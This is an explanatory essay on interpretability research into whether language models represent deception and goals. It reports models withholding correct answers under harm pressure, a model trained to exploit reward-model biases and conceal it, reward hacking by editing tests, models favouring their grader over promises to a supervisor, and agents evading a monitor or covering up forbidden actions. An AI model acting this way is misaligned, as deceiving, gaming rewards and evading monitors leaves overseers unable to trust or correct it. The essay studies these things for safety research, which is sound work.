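A small experiment at Anthropic shows the value of studying the mechanism behind an apparently deceptive answer. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent (62 of 129).

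This looks like deliberate withholding. The researchers considered three explanations. The threat might have changed which answer the model took to be correct. The model might have selected the right answer and then switched it at the last moment. Or something might have prevented the model from selecting the right answer at all.

One test of the first explanation used a dictionary feature that normally responds to correct answers. Under harm pressure the feature was less active overall, but it still favoured the right answer in 93 per cent of cases. So the model usually still registered which answer was right.

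The other two explanations depend on attention heads. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies the most information from the tokens with the highest scores. Certain heads normally give the correct option a high score because its key contains the "correct answer" feature and the query contains a feature for needing an answer. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended more to the wrong option, which ruled out the explanation that the model switched answers after the heads had run.

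The interference came mainly from a feature in the query that the researchers call "refuse and redirect". It combines with features for harmful content in the keys to lower an option's score. As an invented example, suppose the right option gets 3 points for being correct and loses 4 for looking harmful, while the wrong option gets none and loses 0.5. Their scores are −1 and −0.5, so the head copies the wrong letter. Without the refusal feature, the scores would be 3 and 0. When the researchers suppressed this feature in Claude, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. Making the wrong option look more harmful instead raised accuracy to 81 per cent.

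The study is a good test of the four claims about clusters because it has two candidates, the "correct answer" feature and the refusal feature. Both carry relevant information. The "correct answer" feature usually distinguishes right answers from wrong ones even when the model's answer doesn't, and the refusal feature is consistently active on the harmful versions of the questions.

There is also good evidence that the network uses the refusal feature. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked as well as suppressing it everywhere, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The interaction between the refusal and harm features was also 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Pushing equally hard on other features would be a useful further control.

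The claim that the feature means deception has much weaker support. In ordinary conversations, the feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else. It also seems to be involved when a user lists medical symptoms and the model recommends seeing a doctor, and when a user asks for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a genuine one. Neither reply is meant to create a false belief. However, when the model can answer only with one of two letters, redirecting the user away from one means giving the other.

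The accuracy figure is also evidence against a deliberate lie. A model that knew the right answers and consistently chose the wrong ones would have scored close to 0. Claude scored close to chance, which fits the finding that the two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often receiving slightly more.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model as a whole can think with the concept. The medical and invoice cases suggest that the refusal feature has several uses, but nobody asked the model whether it had answered wrongly on purpose, or checked whether the feature helps it reason about other people's lies. There is decent evidence that the model holds a belief and gives answers that contradict it, but not that it intends to mislead. Even the evidence for the belief depends on treating the "correct answer" feature as a belief, and the feature might instead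 mean "the answer an examiner would want".

Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They found that the base model answered every question correctly despite the threats, so the behaviour appeared in later training. They don't yet know whether that training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

### Why there are so few good examples

Testing a deception detector requires examples of a model deceiving someone and of a model being honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

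One scale for deception is adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but this is instinct. A dog may whine at the door without needing to go out, because whining has led to playtime before. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. One can distinguish the dog's case from the poker player's by changing what the audience believes. If the owner is obviously sceptical and the dog still whines as before, it has probably learnt a habit.

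Models need the same test, and the answer often isn't obvious. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learnt to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this, or just picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

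Role play further complicates claims that a model represents deception. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher.

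Asking a model about realism can make it detect that a scenario is artificial, so these answers don't establish what Gemini had detected while playing the part. The stage directions are better evidence because Gemini wrote them before anyone asked about realism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and then found it very difficult to get it to say it was Gemini. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. So when Gemini says "I am Qwen" after being told that it is, it may be sincerely wrong, and a deception detector that doesn't flag the statement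 may be right.

They also tried harm pressure on another Google model, Gemma 3 27B, using a question about viruses and a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then said the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to make the user believe the answer would be unlikely to add that. Perhaps Gemma was trying to refuse while following an instruction to reply with one letter, though it might also have been trying to deceive the user and doing it badly.

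Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researchers still have to know what the model believes, and decide whether a line in a story counts.
- They could rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If it writes that it intends to deceive, the label is fairly safe, but the researchers would wrongly label any unwritten plans honest.
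- They could train a false belief into a model. They would then have to check that the model had acquired it, which is the original problem again, and harder still if they had also trained the model to hide it.
- They could study agents at work, whose actions may contradict their words, though real situations allow more explanations.
- They could hope that detectors built on simple cases also work on strategic ones. Perhaps they do, but nobody can confirm it without strategic examples.

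These objections are strong, but how much they matter depends on what the detector is for. A company that wants to catch agents lying about failed tests can collect examples of such lies without deciding whether they come from habit or strategy. Smith and colleagues recommend something similar. The distinction matters when the company wants assurance about a model that might notice the monitoring and change its approach. A habit would probably continue and show up in ordinary tests, while a strategy might not.

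### Two views of what a belief is

A disagreement about what it takes to have a belief underlies the labelling problem. On the representational view, a believer must have an internal structure that represents what it believes. Smith and colleagues prefer an interpretational view, taken from Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. On this view, an internal representation might be enough for a belief, but it isn't necessary.

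The two views disagree about tacit knowledge. For example, a chess network might move its knights legally without any internal state that represents the rule. If a model's deceptions arose in a similar way, an interpretationist could still call them deceptions, but the model's activations would contain no "deception" cluster.

It is also difficult to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. If we know two of someone's beliefs, desires and actions, we can usually work out the third. For example, we can guess what a dog believes from what it does because we know that it wants the food. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and in conversation its only actions are words. If it says one thing and later the opposite, neither statement is obviously the sincere one. A model acting as an agent provides more evidence because it does more than talk. If it says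 that it has deleted a file and then opens the file, its behaviour suggests that it believed the file was still there.

Even good evidence that a model believes a user will be misled can leave that belief somewhat vague. Someone who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is in a coat pocket or on the bed. An interpretationist can accept that there is sometimes no further fact to discover about what a person believes, and the same may be true of a model.

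Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They look for them in language models for the practical reasons that the behavioural evidence is thin and access to the internals is excellent. This seems sensible, but it means that finding no deception cluster is weaker evidence of honesty than finding one is of deception. In the harm pressure study, the model counts as believing the right answer whether or not belief requires internal representations, because its "correct answer" feature usually favoured the right option and it answered correctly whenever the threat was absent.

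### What training on answers can't guarantee

Developers might try to train dishonesty out of a model instead of detecting it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honest reporting.

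In this framework, the world is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider true.

Suppose an engineer is training an agent to label programs as correct or faulty, and the engineer's own labels for all 1,000 training programs are right. An honest agent that recognises every fault gets full marks, and so does an evaluation simulator, which predicts the label the engineer would give. If a later program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent calls it faulty and the simulator calls it correct. The training examples fit both policies equally well, just as the emeralds examined so far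 fit both "green" and "grue".

The result assumes that:

- the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and understand the questions in the same way;
- the agent isn't mistaken about what it directly observes;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other conditions;
- the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training.

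Under these assumptions, training *may* produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose marks whenever the evaluator was wrong.

The result for perfect feedback depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honesty if it were simpler than modelling an engineer. The theorem doesn't give a probability for either outcome, but it does show that perfect marks in training don't prove that a model is honest. The assumption of shared variables makes the problem easier than it really is, because a model may have concepts that people don't.

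Friedl and colleagues leave the study of feedback based on a model's internals to future work. Such feedback might distinguish the two agents, but a probe can have the same ambiguity. If its labels come from the engineer, "faulty" and "the engineer would call this faulty" coincide on all 1,000 programs. Researchers could test the probe on programs with bugs that they planted and the engineer missed. The probe should respond to those bugs if it detects faults, but not if it detects the engineer's opinion. This is a better test than another thousand easy programs, but it works only for known bugs.

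It isn't clear that an evaluation simulator would be deceiving anyone. It would assert things it believed to be false, but perhaps only to get good marks, with no interest in what the engineer ended up believing.

### How far to trust a monitor

Internal monitors have become more attractive as models' written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These cases are closer to the examples Smith and colleagues wanted, because a cover-up involves actions as well as words, though its purpose still needs investigating.

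Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey's team judged these tools not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement deserves some weight because the team builds the monitors and would have reason to promote them.

A monitor can be useful and still fall far short of that role. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 18.9 per cent of cases when it flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns. If an agent falsifies something in one turn out of every 1,000, then in 100,000 turns the probe would catch about 19 of the 100 falsifications and raise 999 false alarms. A reviewer would find 19 falsifications in the 1,018 flagged turns, compared with about one in the same number of turns chosen at random. That would help the reviewer a great deal, but the probe would still miss about 81 of the 100 falsifications.

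### One kind of deception or several

Whether a monitor will work on new cases of deception depends on what those cases share inside the model. The most convenient possibility Smith and colleagues describe is a single feature that is always active when the model deceives. A detector could use this feature even if it were only a reliable by-product of the deception. At the other extreme, a model could store its replies in an enormous table, so finding one lie would not help anyone find another. No real model works like that, but a model could still have many separate mechanisms that produce similar results. Smith and colleagues expect this for simpler, habitual kinds of deception.

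In late 2025 they thought that current models shared one mechanism for complex deception, writing out a plan first, which made such deception easy to detect by reading. But models shared this mechanism because of their limitations, not because deception requires it, and it becomes less dependable as models learn to reason without writing.

The refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is some evidence that there are several kinds of deception. It responds to harmful requests and has no obvious role when an agent hides a failed test. A researcher could check this by suppressing the feature and seeing whether the agent still hid the failure. If it did, "deception" would be a label for cases that look alike but need different treatment.

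The cases may still share some parts. A model that withholds an answer and a model that hides a failed test both need to register what is true, and they might do so in the same way even if the rest of the process differs, much as insect and vertebrate eyes share the gene pax-6. A monitor could then look for a mismatch between what the model registers as true and what it says. It would also flag lines the model writes for a con man in a user's play, because a mismatch doesn't reveal what the model is trying to achieve.

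## Claims that a model represents goals

Even an accurate lie detector doesn't reveal what a liar is trying to achieve. Similarly, a model may have a state that represents an outcome without trying to bring that outcome about. A birdwatcher, for example, can keep track of the same robin as a cat without trying to catch it.

The cat's representation of the robin helps select what the cat does next. If a fence blocks the direct route, the cat takes another route to the same goal. The cat stops stalking once it has caught the robin. The birdwatcher's representation may be just as accurate, but it doesn't control any stalking.

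A cluster labelled "reward" shows at most that a model represents reward, which it could do without pursuing it. Language models learn from a great deal of text about rewards, graders and exams, so they probably represent all of these. Even if interventions show that a network uses the cluster, the network may use it for something other than getting reward. For example, an agent that debugs a training script has to represent reward, and an honest agent has to represent a flaw in a test to report it.

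### What an intervention should change

According to the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was certain to cause the same outcome.

They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, and the risk and trouble of setting the fire subtract 30. Burning the garage then gives him 70, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving it alone would give him 100 and he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still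 light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows he will.

In general, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π′,

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. For Bob's payment, this is 70 ≤ 100.

The definition refers to sets of outcomes because agents often act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating gives her 4. If she were guaranteed one benefit either way, keeping the money would give her only 3, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would give her 6, so she would keep it. Someone who tested one benefit at a time would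 wrongly conclude that she intended none of them.

An intended outcome can be a means to a further goal. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

Researchers rarely know a model's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is certain. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

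The definition is about actions and outcomes, not activations, but it has consequences for anyone who edits activations. If a model is after high reward, a researcher should be able to get these results:

- Making the model believe that it will get full marks whatever it does should stop the behaviour that served to get them.
- Making it believe that a different action now earns the marks should make it switch to that action.
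- Removing the aim, but not the model's beliefs, should stop it pursuing marks while it can still explain how the marking works.

Removing the concept of reward instead should make the model worse at explaining the marking as well.

Such tests are easy to get wrong, because guaranteeing an outcome in a prompt can change much else about the situation. Ward and colleagues found this problem with GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit, and it stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, which fits the definition well. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for,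 or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

### A maze agent with a movable target

Games allow cleaner tests because researchers can move the objects. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, even when the coin was directly in front of it. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the agent therefore hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route. On the original levels, nobody could have told that the two agents had different goals.

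In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a similar agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was correct 71.4 per cent of the time.

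About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' values with values from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese.

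Mini and colleagues found that setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. They believed they were the first to find a goal representation inside a trained network of this kind. The agent pursued the new target by whatever route the maze allowed, which is good evidence that it kept the same goal when its route changed.

But the edit seems to have changed where the network registered the cheese, not whether it sought cheese. Similarly, playing a recording of a robin behind a shed can redirect a cat without changing what the cat wants. Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector often made the agent behave as if it hadn't seen any cheese, but adding it had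 no effect. If the vector had set how strongly the agent wanted cheese, adding it should probably have made the agent seek cheese more.

The channels are therefore better described as the agent's information about its target. The agent's goal would lie in how later layers turn that information into moves. The game ended when the agent reached the cheese, so no one could observe whether it would stop pursuing the cheese after succeeding.

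### Networks that predicted reward without the obvious concept

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict reward in CoinRun but don't act. Something like them might serve as part of an agent's motivation. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and every other step earns 0, so the obvious concept to look for is the distance between the player's character and the coin.

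On new examples from the same source, the two main networks had average squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean. Filan then edited 16 images in which the character reached the coin, moving the coin so that the character jumped up to meet it. The networks had predicted rewards of about 9.7 for the originals, but they predicted 0.15 and 0.3 on average for the edited versions, although the character still reached the coin. They also predicted substantial rewards for images of random noise. One network predicted about 40 when its two input frames showed different noise and about 70 when they showed the same noise, far above the game's maximum of 10.

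Probes found only a rough representation of distance. When both the character and the coin were in view, the best probe's error was about half that of guessing the mean. This alone doesn't show that the networks lacked the concept, since they might have represented some odd function of the distance. The same probes did no better when Filan tried them on networks trained to judge distances between coloured dots. The edited images are stronger evidence, because a network that represented the distance and used it properly would have got them right.

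A researcher with only ordinary game images could easily have found a cluster for high-reward moments and called it "reaching the coin". The name would have been wrong, even though it fitted nearly every example. An agent motivated by one of these networks might prefer looking at noise to collecting coins.

### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a goal in a language model themselves, like the secret habit of exploiting reward models' biases mentioned earlier. In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a model they had trained to do this and to hide it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

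1. Train the model on invented documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and for unnecessary decimal places.
2. Train it to prefer answers that exploit many of these biases over answers that exploit few, leaving out five biases altogether.
3. Train it to resist attempts to make it confess.

The trained model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which it had read about but never practised exploiting. Separate habits wouldn't produce this, but an aim of pleasing reward models would. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers didn't generalise in the same way, so similar training examples can produce either habits or something closer to a goal.

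After the third stage, the model almost never confessed under automated questioning. The researchers then examined the 20 entries of a sparse autoencoder that were most active at the start of the model's reply. One was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents about biases.

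This suggests the model connected its odd behaviours with what it had read about reward models. But in the original Llama, the same entry responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, with some machine learning. Its meaning may have changed in training, or it may respond to a mixture of things. Sheshadri and colleagues report no test of suppressing the entry. If all the exploits disappeared together while the model could still describe the biases, the entry would look like part of the aim. If the model could no longer describe them either, the entry would look more like a concept.

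### The signal that accompanies reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was for, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the code. In September 2026, Goodfire reported reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. The company also found a direction in activations that accompanies hacking, by subtracting one average activation from another on simple, artificial examples of code. It reported that probes for this direction detected cases of hacking that monitors reading the model's written reasoning missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data.

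The company concluded that models "know" when they are reward hacking. To show that the direction wasn't a spurious correlate, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image.

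These texts are good evidence that the direction is related to cheating in general, not just to some quirk of the code examples. They are also a reason not to call it an aim. A model that reads about dishonest computer manufacturers isn't trying to cheat at anything. Three readings of the signal make different predictions:

| What the model is doing | Recognition of cheating | Aim to cheat | Correlate of an exploitable test |
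|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about somebody else's cheating | active | inactive | inactive |
| Solving a task honestly without noticing that its test is flawed | inactive | inactive | active |
| Noticing the flaw and reporting it | active | inactive | active |
| Searching for a flaw in a sound test | perhaps active | active | inactive |

Recognition currently fits best, because it is the only reading that predicts the results for internet texts. The signal may still respond to several things at once. Goodfire's examples of hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, and an honest agent might do either. Recognition and aim can also share a state, since a burglar planning a theft uses the same concept of theft as a detective investigating one. This may not matter much for a monitor, but if the signal also appears when an agent reports a flaw, penalising it in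 training might teach agents not to report flaws.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts some causal evidence from Anthropic. Probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit from ones that weren't, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the network uses that representation. But it could do so without having reward as its goal. Students who want to learn also read the mark scheme to find out what a question is asking for, and they might score lower without it.

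### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences when they conflict with other people's. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor test, because models may recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

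They changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. The documents described what various parties preferred, but never showed a model acting on it. If they had described only the grader's preferences, the result would have been ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please the users. So the researchers trained two copies with opposite beliefs:

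- In one copy, the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative.
- In the other, the developer prefers f and the grader prefers the alternative.

The measure is the rate of f in the first copy minus its rate in the second. A positive value means the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

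They also set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't complete the task without it:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents than before, probably because the documents made honesty more salient. That affects the individual rates, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much larger for the late checkpoint.

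The method also worked fairly well on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated by editing its tests. On one choice of coding style, this version favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, against 33 for the original model. The result was less convincing for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

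These results come closer to showing that a model has a goal than a cluster labelled "grader" could. When the late checkpoint's beliefs about what earned reward changed, its actions changed too, as we would expect if it were honest or dishonest only as a means to reward. But the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and a failure to find a gap might only mean that the documents didn't change those beliefs.

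The experiment also left out the guarantee in Ward and colleagues' definition. A further set of documents could supply it by describing a grader that gives full marks to every answer. If the late checkpoint had been breaking its promises to get reward, it would no longer have a reason to. If it still broke them, it might have a separate drive to finish tasks.

### Does a goal have to be somewhere inside?

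None of these experiments on o3 required the researchers to find a goal in its activations. On one view they don't need to, because a goal is a pattern in what a system does. This view parallels the interpretational view of belief, and Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition fits it well. Three distances partly predict where the maze agent will go, and someone could use them without knowing about its channels.

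A goal may also be spread across a network, so that identifying it with particular channels leaves part of it out. Moving the real cheese redirected the maze agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so some of its cheese-seeking must depend on other parts of the network.

But it can be too easy to ascribe goals on the basis of behaviour. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could apply to almost anything that adapts. A thermostat would count as intending a warm room because it turns the heating off once the room is warm. They reply that the description is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. This seems reasonable, but it makes having a goal a matter of degree.

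Goals are harder to tell apart when they have led to the same behaviour in every test so far, like those of the honest agent and the evaluation simulator. If one of two such models will start lying when nobody is checking, the two must already differ internally, but we can't learn how from their past answers. This is the best argument for looking at internal states, particularly when a test that would separate the goals is dangerous or the model would recognise it as a test.

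Someone who thinks of goals as patterns can answer that the pattern includes what a model would do in tests nobody has run yet. Højmark and colleagues ran one such test and found the difference. The answer is fair, but to run the test they had to alter the model's weights to create beliefs it would probably have doubted if given them in a prompt. In practice, the two approaches overlap.

Researchers who examine a model's activations still need cases that distinguish between the candidate goals, as they did for deception, and there may be candidates that nobody has considered. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

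For example, one model might want high scores for their own sake, while another wants them so that its developers won't retrain it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a measure that doesn't distinguish the two. A researcher could try to tell them apart by changing each model's belief about whether low scores lead to retraining. If both models came to believe that low scores don't lead to retraining, only the first should keep pursuing high scores. If no single state turned out to be responsible for this difference, the models would still have different goals, but the difference would be spread across their weights.
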